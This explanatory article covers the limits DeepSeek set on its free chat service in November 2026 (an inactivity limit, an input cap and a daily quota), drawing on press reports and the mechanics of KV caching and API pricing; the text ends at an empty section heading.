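# DeepSeek's November 2026 limits on free users

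## DeepSeek's free chat service and what changed in mid-November 2026

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, founded by Liang Wenfeng. It trains large language models, which are programs that read text and write a reply. It drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a model that anyone could download and run.

Most people know DeepSeek through its free chat service, an app and a website where they can talk with a model in writing, have it search the web and give it files to read. Developers mostly use the paid API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send text to a DeepSeek model and get the reply back. DeepSeek deducts the price from the developer's prepaid balance.

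The free chat service had about 130 million monthly users in June 2026, according to the research firm QuestMobile. It was the third-largest AI app in China, after Doubao with 382 million and Qwen with 167 million, although its audience had shrunk by 20.3% in a year. The finance column Cainengquan (财能圈, 2026) relays these figures in *DeepSeek产品部！1.3亿人免费用的AI变现模式参考* and adds that the service had no subscriptions or advertising. DeepSeek's annualized revenue had passed a billion dollars, almost all of it from the API. The November 2026 limits therefore affected a large group of users who brought the company almost no revenue.

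### Tokens and context

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes. One Chinese character is usually less than one token. The context is all the text that a model reads before it writes a reply, including the earlier turns of the conversation.

A two-character greeting is enough to show both. In late November DeepSeek added a token counter to its Android app, and in one press test a user typed 你好 ("hello"). The counter showed 60 input tokens and 51 output tokens, as the columnist Gao Heng Shuo (高恒说, 2026), in *DeepSeek给智能装上了电表*, reports. A developer who sent the same exchange through the API at peak hours would pay 2 yuan per million input tokens and 8 yuan per million output tokens for the model called Flash, so the greeting and its reply come to

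60 × 2/1,000,000 + 51 × 8/1,000,000 = 0.000528 yuan.

Two characters cannot account for 60 tokens. The rest is presumably text that DeepSeek adds before every conversation, such as instructions to the model, which is part of the context even though the user never sees it.

The context grows with every turn because the model has no lasting memory of a conversation. As the Chinese technology outlet Chaping (差评) explains in *没收过钱的DeepSeek，限个流就成罪人了？* (2026), the model has to reread the whole exchange for each new message. If the user in the example replied with ten more tokens, the model would have to read roughly 60 + 51 + 10 = 121 tokens. Stored intermediate results can sometimes spare DeepSeek part of this repeated work. Some of the writers whose complaints Chaping collected had built up 400,000 to 500,000 characters of fiction and character notes in the app, and at that length the model receives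 a great deal of old text with even a one-word message.

### The three limits and when they appeared

In mid-November 2026 users of the free chat service ran into three new restrictions:

- **Inactivity limit:** users can no longer continue a long conversation that they have left unused for more than seven days.
- **Input cap:** a single message can contain at most about 40,000 characters.
- **Daily quota:** after a certain amount of use, which DeepSeek has not published, the service refuses further messages that day.

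Press accounts differ by one day on when the limits began. TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026), which drew at least partly on the Chinese technology site IT Home, dated the first user reports to Sunday 15 November. IT Home's article, *算力承压* (IT之家, 2026), appeared shortly before noon on Monday 16 November and dated the user reports to the day before. The technology site Zhidx (智东西), in *DeepSeek长对话受限，网友喊话梁文锋：收点钱吧* (2026), also wrote on Monday that the news had been spreading since "yesterday". On 20 November, Chaping also gave the 15th as the starting date.

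Most other outlets give the date as 16 November. One of the earliest reports, National Business Daily's (每日经济新闻) *因算力不足，DeepSeek对App/网页版限额使用* (2026), was published at 11:33 that morning. It relayed a report by another newspaper, the STAR Market Daily, and its opening sentence gives the 16th as the date of that report. The limits also became a trending topic on the social network Weibo that Monday, according to an article by the news site The Paper that Hualong (华龙网) republished as *DeepSeek“限额”？* (2026). The 16th is therefore best understood as the day the story broke. The first notices very probably reached users on the 15th, though the evidence is users' posts as reporters summarised them, and DeepSeek has confirmed neither date.

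The company was preparing at least the daily quota before that weekend was over. On Saturday 14 November, IT Home reported in *DeepSeek前端代码出现“额度耗尽”提示，开发者猜测将首次推出C端付费方案* (2026) that developers had found quota management in the browser code of DeepSeek's website. While a page was open, the code checked every five minutes how much quota remained for each model. It also contained a message telling users that they had reached their limit and should try again once the quota had recovered. The code does not show that anyone had reached a limit by Saturday. The developers took it as a sign that a paid plan was coming, but the notices that appeared a day later were about busy servers instead.

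### Who was affected

The limits apply to DeepSeek's app and website. The business news organisation Yicai (第一财经) notes in *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (2026) that API customers kept their own arrangements, with separate request limits and per-token billing. The Paper and Chaping make the same distinction. A developer who also chats in the app is therefore subject to the limits there but can continue through the API.

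Users of the free chat service encountered the limits at different times and in different forms. On 16 November ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技), in *DeepSeek被曝收紧App及网页端额度* (2026), reported the input cap only for "some users". Four days later a guide by the technology site ifanr, *告别“服务器繁忙”与长对话限制，这几招让你继续畅用DeepSeek* (爱范儿, 2026), described a growing number of people who had discovered the limits within the past two days. Some users reported that DeepSeek closed their long conversations after 72 hours instead of seven days.

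DeepSeek may have introduced the limits in stages, but most of these reports would make sense even if it hadn't, because people discover a limit only when they reach it. Chaping's view is that someone who asks about ten questions a day would hardly notice any change. Someone without an old, long conversation would not see the notice about inactivity. The 72-hour cases are harder to explain this way because the rule itself seems to have differed between users or changed over time. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many of the 130 million monthly users reached any of the limits.

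### Notices, user reports and the missing announcement

DeepSeek has addressed the limits only in a few short on-screen notices, which reporters know from users' screenshots and their own tests. In the notice about old conversations, DeepSeek blamed "insufficient computing capacity" and said the service no longer supported long conversations inactive for more than seven days. It suggested opening a new conversation, or exporting the old one and continuing it in another app. In a different notice, it told users who had used up their daily quota that they had reached the limit "because the servers are busy".

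DeepSeek stated both the inactivity limit and the reason for it. It also said that there is a daily quota, but gave a vaguer reason and did not say how large the quota is. The only information about its size comes from users, some of whom said they hit it after less than two hours.

The 40,000-character figure is the least well supported. IT Home, National Business Daily and the rest report it without quoting a notice that contains it, and some explicitly attribute it to users. Zhidx quotes a notice asking users to shorten an overlong message, but that notice gives no number. The figure recurs across the coverage, but this is weak confirmation because the articles often draw on one another or on the same posts.

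Several headlines attribute all three limits to a shortage of computing capacity. Xiaguang AI Lab (霞光AI实验室), in *免费AI的好日子，到头了？* (2026), is more exact and connects DeepSeek's explicit statement about capacity with the limit on old conversations. When Zhidx uploaded a 430-page document as a test, DeepSeek gave the same reason for the model reading only the beginning. A shortage could quite plausibly explain the input cap as well. *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (Yicai Global, 2026) cites an industry insider as saying that all three measures help DeepSeek control how many tokens it processes. But this explanation comes from outside DeepSeek, which has not given a reason for the input cap.

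DeepSeek made no general announcement of the limits. On 16 November, IT Home found neither a separate statement nor a timetable for lifting them. That evening the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily (南方都市报) reported the same in *因算力不足DeepSeek限定对话额度，近期故障了10次* (2026), and a day later Yicai Global could find no unified quota policy and no word on whether DeepSeek would remove the restrictions. The company's public status page didn't explain the limits either. It lists outages, and it showed every service running normally when ifeng Tech checked around midday on the 16th. Users had to work out the rules from the notices and from one another. Yicai, which was otherwise fairly sympathetic to the company's priorities, argued that a product of this size needs more transparent rules.

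### The earlier limits of May 2026

DeepSeek had already restricted free users in May 2026, according to an article published by the newspaper 21st Century Business Herald on 18 November. The company announced a limit on how often free users could repeat a request within a short time, and it stopped them from uploading files in expert mode, one of the modes of the chat service. The article's headline and opening paragraphs are therefore wrong to call the November measures the first restrictions on free users since DeepSeek's founding. The financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网) republished the article as *DeepSeek成立以来首次限制免费用户* (2026).

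The newspaper defends the distinction by pointing to the purpose of the May rules, which it describes as a tentative move against heavy users who connected automated programs on their own computers to the free chat service, getting for free what DeepSeek sells through its API. That explanation fits the limit on repeated requests well, since a person typing by hand will seldom send requests fast enough to trigger it. It fits the end of file uploads less well, because everyone lost the ability to have a document read in expert mode, whether or not they used an automated program. The newspaper does not cite DeepSeek as the source for this motive, so it should be read as the reporter's interpretation.

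The November limits, by contrast, restrict message length, total daily use and returning to old conversations, and a person typing by hand can reach all of them. An employee of a Shanghai start-up that builds AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) told the newspaper that users would find it much harder to refine a complicated task over many turns. The employee also said they would no longer be able to use the chat for everyday office jobs such as translating a report, checking a complete set of code or converting a file.

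The last part of this argument probably goes too far, because users reported a 40,000-character limit on a single message, not on everything the model can consider in one turn. Many reports are shorter than that, and a user could in principle split a longer one across several messages, at least until the daily quota ran out. But the argument is broadly right. In May DeepSeek restricted a pattern of requests and one function in one mode, and in November it restricted ordinary conversation.

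The available reporting supports a narrower version of the headline, that these were the first limits on how much free users could write and how long they could continue a conversation. Users also learned of the November limits differently from the May restrictions. The newspaper says DeepSeek announced the May restrictions. It also uses "announced" once for the November limits, but it cites no statement, and it opens by saying that they came to light through reports.

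### Status at the end of November

Press reports suggest that the limits were still in place two weeks after they appeared. Xiaguang AI Lab described all three in the present tense on 23 November. On 27 November, coverage turned to the token counter, which came with version 2.10.0 of the Android app and also appeared on the website for some users. After each turn, it shows the number of tokens, their price at API rates and the share of the available context the conversation has filled. Zhou Xialin (周夏林, 2026) tested the counter for the Zhejiang outlet Tide News in *DeepSeek悄然上线资费查询功能，免费午餐要结束了？* and found that the chat was still free. DeepSeek had not said whether it would start charging.

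The latest dated account is Chen Yifan's (陈伊凡, 2026) *DeepSeek 给免费对话标了价，谁先赚到钱*, written for the business site Huxiu and dated the evening of 28 November. It lists the input cap, the daily quota and the inactivity limit as current restrictions and notes that DeepSeek had published no plan to charge ordinary users. Chen mentions the limits as background to the price display, so the article is weaker evidence than a fresh test would be. No relaxation, further tightening or official set of rules is known between then and early December 2026.

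## The limit on inactive long conversations

The reason for the inactivity limit depends on what DeepSeek stores between two messages and how long it keeps that data. A conversation that nobody is using seems to cost the company nothing, and Chaping expected its readers to wonder why DeepSeek would block people who had not used its servers for a week.

### The notice and the 72-hour reports

Users who opened an old conversation saw a notice advising them to start a new one or export the history. IT Home quotes the notice as saying that DeepSeek "no longer supports" such conversations, which sounds permanent. Yicai paraphrases this as a temporary block, but nothing in the quoted text indicates that it is temporary.

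DeepSeek did not define a long conversation. The quoted notice gives no number of characters, turns or tokens, and the press has not reported a threshold. The wording implies that people can still return to a short conversation after a week. The only reported lengths come from complaints, such as those of the novelists with 400,000 to 500,000 characters of text, so it is unclear whether a conversation a tenth as long would also count.

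The evidence for a 72-hour version of the rule is weaker than the evidence for seven days. IT Home and National Business Daily quote the seven-day notice word for word, but Yicai and Chaping base the 72-hour figure on users' descriptions, and neither quotes a notice with that number. One angry commenter in Chaping's article asked what it was supposed to mean that they couldn't chat after 72 hours. The commenter had probably read the number somewhere, since few people would time the interval themselves. It is also unclear whether these users had especially long conversations.

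### Blocked conversations and deleted conversations

A user who can no longer continue a conversation may still have access to its text. DeepSeek suggested exporting the history, which users could not do if the company had already deleted it. Chaping, Yicai and IT Home all describe blocked conversations, but none reports that a history disappeared.

Some coverage blurred this difference. Yang Liang's article for the technology site DoNews, *曝 DeepSeek 应用及网页端实施限额，长对话与日额度双双受限* (杨亮, 2026), repeats the notice correctly. But the page's short summary, the kind search engines display, describes conversations as being "cleared" (清空) after seven days. Anyone who read only the summary would think DeepSeek was erasing people's chats.

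The limit ends the model's access to the conversation's history. A novelist can still read and copy the old chapters, but the model can't use them when it writes the next one. Yicai points out that the user may have to supply the information again in a new conversation. DeepSeek has not said how long it will keep the text of blocked conversations, so exporting them is a sensible precaution.

When a conversation lies idle, DeepSeek deletes the intermediate results that the model calculated while reading the text. Users never see these results.

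### Why an old conversation is expensive to resume

In each of its layers, a language model calculates sets of numbers called keys and values for every token. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to find which parts of the text matter, and combines the corresponding values. The stored keys and values are called the KV cache.

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the text before it, so when the user adds a message to the end of a conversation, the model can reuse all the earlier ones. If someone changed a word at the beginning, the model would have to recalculate everything from that point on.

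In a chat, this works as follows:

1. The user sends a message, and the service gives the model the whole conversation with the new message at the end.
2. The model processes all the text for which it has no stored results and calculates the keys and values. This stage is the prefill, and the reply cannot begin until it is finished.
3. The model writes the reply one token at a time and adds each new token to the KV cache.
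4. DeepSeek saves the KV cache.
5. When the next message arrives, DeepSeek loads the cache, and the prefill covers little more than the new message.
6. If the user stays away for long enough, DeepSeek deletes the cache. The next message, however short, then requires a prefill of the entire conversation.

A long conversation can take more computation to resume after it has been inactive, because its cache may be gone. If a user sends "hello" an hour after their last message, while the conversation is still cached, the model processes only a few new tokens. If they send it after the cache has gone, the model has to process the whole conversation again, which may be as long as a book.

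### Where DeepSeek keeps the cache and for how long

DeepSeek has saved KV caches for API customers since August 2024. The company explained in *DeepSeek API Introduces Context Caching on Disk* (DeepSeek, 2024) that its V2 model had made the caches small enough to store on cheap disks. It recommended the feature for uses including role-play with extensive character settings and many turns. Two years later, people who role-played this way on the free chat service were among those who lost continuity.

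DeepSeek's guide for developers, *Context Caching*, gives the example of a conversation in which the user asks for the capital of China and then for the capital of the United States. The second request begins by repeating the first question, so DeepSeek can read that part from disk, which it calls a cache hit. DeepSeek saves a cache entry at the end of each user message and each reply. This suits conversations because each new request begins with all the previous turns. DeepSeek does not guarantee a hit, and it deletes unused caches "usually within a few hours to a few days".

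*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on the V4.1 Flash model that DeepSeek released on 10 September 2026, gives a more exact figure. It distinguishes between the cache that the model is using and the copy that DeepSeek keeps for later. The cache in use needs the fast memory of the GPUs, the processors that run the model. DeepSeek stores the copy on solid-state drives (SSDs) or in the servers' ordinary memory, and guarantees that it will last at least 72 hours.

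DeepSeek keeps one part of the cache for only a few minutes, much less time than the rest. This part is a separate set of keys and values that every layer uses for the most recent 128 tokens, in addition to those for the whole text. If the user returns after it has been deleted, the model restores an approximation by processing the last 128 tokens again. The researchers found that this barely affects the quality of the replies.

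The computation needed to resume a conversation therefore rises in jumps. If the user returns after a minute, the model has to process only the new message. After a day, it also has to process 128 older tokens, which adds a trivial amount. Once DeepSeek has deleted the main cache, the model has to process the whole conversation.

DeepSeek wrote the guide for developers who use the API, and it has not explained how it stores conversations in the free chat service. The free service probably stores them in much the same way, because it runs the same model and this storage makes the model cheap to run. According to ifanr's *DeepSeek发布新模型，Flash把Pro给干掉了* (爱范儿, 2026), V4.1 Flash went live on the website, in the app and on the API at the same time. Zhidx's *刚刚，DeepSeek新模型上线，长文本缓存硬盘占用暴降88%* (智东西, 2026) also reported the new model in the app that day. DeepSeek could well delete free users' caches sooner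 than those of API users, however.

The guaranteed 72 hours match the shorter period that some users reported. If DeepSeek deletes a cache soon after the guarantee ends, a 72-hour limit would block a long conversation at about the time when resuming it would start to require a full prefill. A seven-day limit would leave up to four days in which a returning user could still cause one. The match makes the 72-hour reports more believable and suggests that DeepSeek may have based the limit on the life of the cache. This evidence is weak, because three days is a round number that DeepSeek could have chosen for other reasons, and 72 hours is only the minimum life of a cache.

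The phrase "a few hours to a few days" also fits both versions of the limit, but it is weaker evidence of what happened in November because DeepSeek used almost the same words in the 2024 announcement, when it was running a much older model.

### GPU memory or rereading

The press offered two explanations for the inactivity limit, which differ on when an old conversation strains DeepSeek's resources. In the first, an idle conversation does so for as long as it exists. Southern Metropolis Daily wrote on 16 November that the KV cache is data in GPU memory, and that conversations left idle for a long time continue to occupy this scarce resource. It cited unnamed analysis that DeepSeek wanted to free that memory for active users.

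The next day, a DoNews brief, *DeepSeek对免费用户实施三重使用限额* (2026), repeated the claim that the limits were meant to recover idle KV caches, without mentioning an analyst. DoNews labels the brief as machine-generated, so it adds no evidence.

Chaping gave the opposite explanation on 20 November. It quoted DeepSeek's phrase about hours and days and concluded that the cache of a week-old conversation is already gone. By this reasoning, the conversation costs almost nothing while idle but becomes expensive when the user returns and the model has to reread it all. Chaping presented this as the probable reason and did not attribute it to DeepSeek.

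Chaping's explanation fits DeepSeek's documents much better. The model does need the cache in GPU memory during a conversation, as Southern Metropolis Daily says, but DeepSeek keeps the copy for a later visit on SSDs or in ordinary server memory. A conversation that has been idle for a week should not be taking up any GPU memory.

The argument has another problem, regardless of where the cache is stored. If DeepSeek only wanted the space, it could delete the cache at any time and let the user continue the conversation, because the model can always rebuild the cache from the text. Blocking the conversation also prevents that rebuilding.

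The first explanation would be more plausible if it were about SSDs. The researchers behind V4.1 Flash name storage as a bottleneck, along with computation and the speed of moving data between machines. If DeepSeek deleted caches earlier to free SSD space, more returning users would cause a full prefill, and a limit on old conversations would avoid that computation. Storage and rereading would then both be reasons for the limit. But only two months before the limits appeared, V4.1 Flash had cut the SSD space needed for a given amount of text to about an eighth of what the previous Flash model required. DeepSeek would have had to store about eight times as much text to fill the same space as before.

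The expiry of the cache can explain why DeepSeek chose inactivity as the test. Yicai makes the more general point that a longer context means more tokens to process and more to store. This is true of every long conversation, including one used daily, so it cannot explain the choice.

DeepSeek has confirmed neither explanation. Its notice uses the word 算力, which literally means computing power and so fits the rereading explanation slightly better than the storage one. But Chinese companies and journalists also use the word loosely for AI hardware in general, so it is weak evidence.

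### A conversation of 200,000 characters

Chaping illustrates its explanation with a conversation of 200,000 Chinese characters. In its documentation, DeepSeek's *Token & Token Usage*, the company gives a rough conversion of 0.6 tokens per Chinese character and warns that the figure varies between models. The conversation then contains about

200,000 × 0.6 = 120,000 tokens.

V4.1 Flash needs 890 bytes of KV cache per token for the main part of the cache, according to the technical report, so the whole conversation takes up

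120,000 × 890 = 106,800,000 bytes,

or about 107 MB. The text itself needs only about 0.6 MB, because the usual encoding takes three bytes for a Chinese character. DeepSeek can thus keep the words of an old conversation in less than a hundredth of the space that the cache requires, which is a good reason to delete one and keep the other.

DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much cache per token, so this conversation would have taken about 47 GB. But even 107 MB is too much to leave in GPU memory for a week. About 750 such conversations would fill a GPU with 80 GB of memory, assuming the model itself took up no space.

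DeepSeek does not publish the cost of a prefill, but its API prices give an indication because developers pay much less for cached input. *DeepSeek宣布降价！最高降幅60%* (刘晓洁, 2026), Liu Xiaojie's report for Yicai, lists the current off-peak prices per million tokens as 0.02 yuan for cached input, 1 yuan for uncached input and 4 yuan for output. All three prices double on weekdays from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00. The model update of 17 October did not change them, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) by the cloud provider Yotta Labs.

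If the cache still exists, reading the 120,000 tokens of history costs

120,000 × 0.02/1,000,000 = 0.0024 yuan.

If the model has to process them again, it costs

120,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.12 yuan.

The second amount is 50 times the first, but still only about 1.8 US cents at the dollar prices Yotta Labs lists. The same money would buy 30,000 output tokens, or roughly 50,000 characters of new replies.

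Chaping estimates that a "hello" sent in such a conversation after the cache is gone puts as much load on the servers as 15 to 40 ordinary turns. The API prices give almost the same range. The table below compares a turn with a cache hit to the first turn after the cache is gone, assuming a 100-token user message. Amounts are in yuan at off-peak prices.

| Length of the reply | Turn with a cache hit | First turn without the cache | Ratio |
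| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 tokens | 0.0031 | 0.1207 | 39 |
| 500 tokens | 0.0045 | 0.1221 | 27 |
| 1,500 tokens | 0.0085 | 0.1261 | 15 |

The ratio falls as replies get longer because the reply costs the same in both cases. Many models can write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and with 5,000 tokens of output the ratio would be only about 6. Peak prices don't change the ratio because they double every amount. Chaping may well have started from the same price list, so the agreement shows that its arithmetic is reasonable, but not that the prices reflect DeepSeek's costs.

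There are reasons to doubt that they do. Before 13 August 2026, the previous Flash model's price for uncached input was 50 times its price for cached input. A price rise that day reduced the ratio to 30, and it returned to 50 with V4.1 Flash. The cost of running the older model is very unlikely to have changed that much overnight, so part of the gap must be a commercial decision. DeepSeek's discount is also unusually large. Yicai's *DeepSeek模型单日吞下8万亿Token，OpenAI打折追赶* (第一财经, 2026) reports that other companies typically charge 10% of the normal price for cached input, whereas DeepSeek charged about 2%. If 10% were closer to the true cost, the first turn with a 500-token reply would equal about 9 ordinary turns instead of 27.

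Counting the calculations leads to the opposite conclusion. V4.1 Flash uses 8 billion of its parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. If the work is proportional to these numbers, the first turn takes about 100 times as much calculation as an ordinary turn with a 500-token reply. The real difference is probably smaller, because GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data from memory when a model writes a reply, and because loading a saved cache also takes time.

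The 2024 announcement reports that, for a prompt of similar length (128,000 tokens) that mostly repeated earlier text, caching cut the wait for the first token of the reply from 13 seconds to half a second. That is a factor of 26, but the model was much older, and a user's waiting time is not the same as GPU use. None of these figures is a good measure of DeepSeek's costs in November 2026. Even by the lowest of them, though, the first message after a long absence is several times as expensive as an ordinary one.

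The extra cost arises only once per visit, because the prefill creates a new cache. Someone who comes back and exchanges 30 messages with 500-token replies would cost a little under twice as much at API prices as someone who had never lost the cache. The expensive visitors are those who open a huge conversation, write one line and leave again for a week, but DeepSeek's limit applies equally to both kinds of visitor.

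DeepSeek's total savings depend on how many people used to return to such conversations, which only the company knows. A million returns to conversations of this size would cost 120,000 yuan at off-peak prices. That is very little for a company with more than a billion dollars in annualized revenue, but the returns would also require a prefill of 120 billion tokens on GPUs that DeepSeek needs for other users. The limit won't eliminate all of this work. If a user pastes all 200,000 characters into a new conversation, which takes at least five messages under the input cap, the model still has to process the same 120,000 tokens. DeepSeek avoids the work only when users give up the old conversation, take it to another company's app or bring back a shorter version, such as a summary of the plot and characters. If they take it to DeepSeek's own API, the company still has to do the prefill, but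 it gets paid for it.

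## The input cap and the daily quota

The input cap and the daily quota apply to new conversations as well as old ones, while the inactivity limit affects only people who return to an old conversation.

### How much text fits in one message

At DeepSeek's rough rate of 0.6 tokens per Chinese character, the longest permitted message contains about

40,000 × 0.6 = 24,000 tokens.

V4.1 Flash has a context of one million tokens, about 42 times the longest message allowed. According to DeepInfra, a company that runs AI models for developers, DeepSeek first trained the model's attention mechanism on sequences of 64,000 tokens and later extended the context to a million. Even the shorter length is more than twice the longest message, so the cap does not reflect a limit of the model.

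It is less clear how much English text fits. The Chinese reports give the cap as 40,000 字 (*zì*). A 字 is one character in Chinese text, but word processors in China usually count a whole English word as one 字. If the service counts every letter and space, the cap allows about 6,500 English words, or 12,000 tokens at DeepSeek's rate of 0.3 tokens per English character. If it counts words, the cap allows about six times as much. The same ambiguity may explain why *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model* (Muller 2026, for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle) quotes DeepSeek as giving its V4 model a context of "one million words". DeepSeek might also have set the cap in tokens, so that the number of characters varies with the text. That would explain why every report says "about" 40,000.

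The size of the cut is unknown because no earlier cap is documented. The STAR Market Daily wrote at 11:20 on 16 November that DeepSeek had "shortened" the maximum to about 40,000 characters, and IT Home used the same verb 24 minutes later. The word implies that the cap was higher before, but neither outlet gives a figure. Later reports that the cap was "compressed" or "reduced" may be based on the first one. DeepSeek's change log has no entry about an input cap up to 13 August 2026, but it mostly covers new models and the API, so it could easily omit a limit in the chat service.

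### What the cap saves

Without a cap, pasting 400,000 characters would require a prefill of about 240,000 tokens. A developer would pay 0.24 yuan for that much uncached input at the off-peak API price. Under the cap, the new text in one message requires at most a tenth of that prefill work.

But the user can divide the text into ten messages. The model then processes the same 240,000 new tokens, and each time it also reads the parts that the user has already sent. If these are still in the KV cache, the repeated reading comes to

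24,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9) = 1,080,000 cached tokens,

which costs another 0.0216 yuan. Dividing the text is thus about 9% more expensive than sending it at once, even before the model writes ten replies instead of one. The context also ends up at least as long.

The cap saves computation only when people send less text, perhaps because they paste the two chapters they need instead of the whole book, or because they give up. It may also help when the servers are busy, since ten small prefills spread over several minutes are easier to fit between other users' requests than one large one. How much DeepSeek gains depends on how many users divide their texts, and there are no figures on that.

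A short message can also make the model read a lot of text. ifanr asked V4.1 Flash through the API to recommend a laptop for about 6,000 yuan, with web search and reasoning turned on. The question was a few dozen characters long, but the model processed about 63,000 input tokens, including 31,500 that were not in the cache. The uncached part alone was larger than a message of 40,000 Chinese characters. ifanr ran this test to show what the API costs, and the free chat service may search differently. Still, a cap on what the user types does little to limit what the model reads when it searches the web.

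### Why a cap on one message is not a limit on context

The 40,000-character cap is the maximum for a single input, as 21st Century Business Herald reported in its list of the restrictions. The Shanghai start-up employee who told the newspaper that users could no longer translate reports in the chat mistook the cap for the size of the context in each turn.

A cap on each message would affect a conversation differently from a limit on the whole context. Suppose a user pastes a report of 30,000 characters, receives a summary of 5,000 and then pastes a second report of 30,000. Both messages are under the cap, and the model can compare the two reports because it reads all 65,000 characters. If the context were limited to 40,000 characters, the model would have to drop most of the first report to make room for the second.

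The *Chat FAQ* for Kimi, a rival Chinese chatbot, describes a real context limit of about 128,000 tokens. According to the FAQ, the model cannot read anything new once a chat reaches that limit. Splitting a text into smaller messages doesn't get around this kind of limit, and Kimi advises users to start a new chat.

The inactivity limit is also evidence against the employee's interpretation. If the model's input never exceeded 40,000 characters, resuming even the longest conversation would require a prefill of only about 24,000 tokens, which would cost about 0.024 yuan at the off-peak API price. DeepSeek would have had little reason to single out long conversations.

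Yicai and The Paper report complaints about blocked conversations, the quota and the length of a single message. Neither mentions users whose model had started to forget the beginning of a conversation, which a context of 40,000 characters would have caused. DeepSeek could have shortened the context without telling anyone. 21st Century Business Herald writes that some foreign companies do this to free users when their servers are overloaded, but its only evidence that DeepSeek did so is the employee's remark.

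The cap slows down some of the jobs that the employee listed, but it doesn't rule them out:

- **Translating a report:** a Chinese report of 100,000 characters needs three messages, but the model can still read the first part when it translates the third, which helps it to use the same terms throughout. An English report could reach the cap after about 6,500 words if the service counts letters.
- **Checking a complete set of code:** here the employee has a better case. At 40 characters a line, a message holds about 1,000 lines, and many programs are much longer. A user would have to paste them file by file, and the daily quota might run out first.
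- **Converting a file:** this depends on whether the user can upload the file, and the cap on typed text may not matter at all.

### Whether uploaded files count

The reports don't say whether the 40,000 characters include the text of uploaded files. Most refer to "text" in a single input, and Yicai Global uses the phrase "a single text input". This wording fits typed or pasted text better than an attached document.

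DeepSeek asks users to shorten a message that is too long, but it seems to limit files by cutting off the text instead. When Zhidx tested a 430-page document, the model read only the beginning. One test with a document this long cannot show whether the cut-off is also 40,000 characters.

Cutting a file short can be worse for the user than blocking a message. Although a user who can't send a message knows that the model hasn't read it, one who overlooks the notice about a file may mistake a summary of its first chapters for a summary of the whole.

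### The notice about the daily quota

Users who ran out of quota saw the message 因服务器繁忙，使用额度已达上限 ("because the servers are busy, the usage quota has reached its limit"). Yicai Global's English version has "your daily usage limit", but the Chinese wording in the press does not include "daily". The evidence that DeepSeek counts use by the day comes from reporters, beginning with the STAR Market Daily, which described a limit on daily use.

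ifanr is more specific. In its guide of 20 November, it describes the quota as a limit on the total number of exchanges per day and tells readers that they can continue the next day. It doesn't give the number or explain how it knows. ifanr may have tested this or heard it from users, but it may also have inferred it from the word "daily" in earlier reports.

The reports of people reaching the quota in less than two hours give only a rough idea of its size. Yicai and The Paper both say the use was continuous, but their wording is so similar that they may be relaying the same post. The number of messages sent in two hours also depends on what the person is doing. Someone who reads long replies carefully might send 20, and someone in a fast role-play might send 200.

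### What is unknown about the quota

DeepSeek has not said whether it counts messages or tokens toward the daily quota. It could instead measure computing time, in which case a question that needs long reasoning would use more of the quota than a greeting. It is also unknown whether regenerating a reply counts.

It is also unclear whether the quota changes with server load. The notice cites busy servers, which could mean that DeepSeek lowers the quota at busy times or that it introduced a fixed quota because its servers are busy in general. Reports of the same person reaching the limit sooner in the afternoon than at night would help to decide between these readings, but the coverage includes none.

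The reset time matters most to people who reach the limit late in the day. A user who runs out at 23:00 would wait one hour if DeepSeek resets the quota at midnight, but until 23:00 the next day if it resets after 24 hours. Either rule fits ifanr's advice to come back the next day. Some services use shorter periods. Kimi, for example, limits how often people can send messages and suggests trying again after two to three hours.

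The code that developers found on DeepSeek's website on 14 November checked each model's quota separately, so using up one might leave another untouched. It repeated the check every five minutes, which would be useful if the quota recovered gradually or changed with the load, but the page would also need repeated checks to account for messages the user had sent from their phone. DeepSeek may not have used this code for the November quota, because the developers who found it connected it with a future paid plan.

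### Quotas in messages, tokens and server load

The quota's unit determines which users it affects. In a hypothetical example, Lin and Mei each send 100-token messages and receive 500-token replies. Lin asks 60 unrelated questions, each in a new conversation. Mei sends 20 messages in a single conversation that already contains 120,000 tokens, the length of the 200,000-character conversation discussed earlier. The table shows each person's daily usage and its cost at off-peak API prices.

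| Measure | Lin: 60 short questions | Mei: 20 messages in a long conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages | 60 | 20 |
| Tokens read and written | 36,000 | 2,526,000 |
| Cost if Mei's conversation is still cached | 0.126 yuan | 0.092 yuan |
| Cost if the cache is gone at her first message | 0.126 yuan | 0.210 yuan |

A quota of 50 messages would stop Lin with ten questions left but would not affect Mei. With a quota of one million tokens, Lin would use less than 4% of it, but Mei would run out at her ninth message because the model processes the whole conversation again with every message.

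Neither unit matches the cost well. Mei uses 70 times as many tokens as Lin, yet her day is cheaper at API prices if her conversation is still in the cache, since nearly all her tokens are cached input. ifanr's laptop question is a real example. When ifanr gave the task to an AI agent instead of the ordinary chat, the agent used about 830 times as many tokens, but the charge was only about 52 times as high. A quota in computing time, or one that gives cached tokens less weight, would better reflect what DeepSeek is short of, but it would be harder to explain to users, who can't see what is in the cache.

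A quota that depends on server load still needs a unit, but its size changes during the day. If DeepSeek allowed 80 messages at quiet times and 15 at busy times, Lin and Mei could both finish at night. On a busy afternoon, Lin would still have 45 questions left to ask and Mei would have five messages left to send. DeepSeek already does something similar with API customers, charging them half price outside peak hours to encourage them to move some of their tasks. Free users could respond to a changing quota only if DeepSeek told them when it was higher.

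If ifanr is right that DeepSeek counts exchanges, the quota favours people like Mei. It would also encourage users to put as much text as possible into each message, up to the input cap. With a hypothetical quota of 50 messages, a user could send at most 50 × 24,000 = 1.2 million tokens of new Chinese text a day. That is more than the model's entire context, so for most people the number of messages would matter much more than the length of each one.

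## Why DeepSeek was short of computing capacity

DeepSeek told users that it lacked computing capacity, but it has not published how many chips it runs or how much of their capacity it uses. Outsiders can check its explanation only indirectly, by estimating demand for its models, examining how reliable its service was in the autumn, and considering how quickly it could have obtained more chips.

### Token counts on OpenRouter

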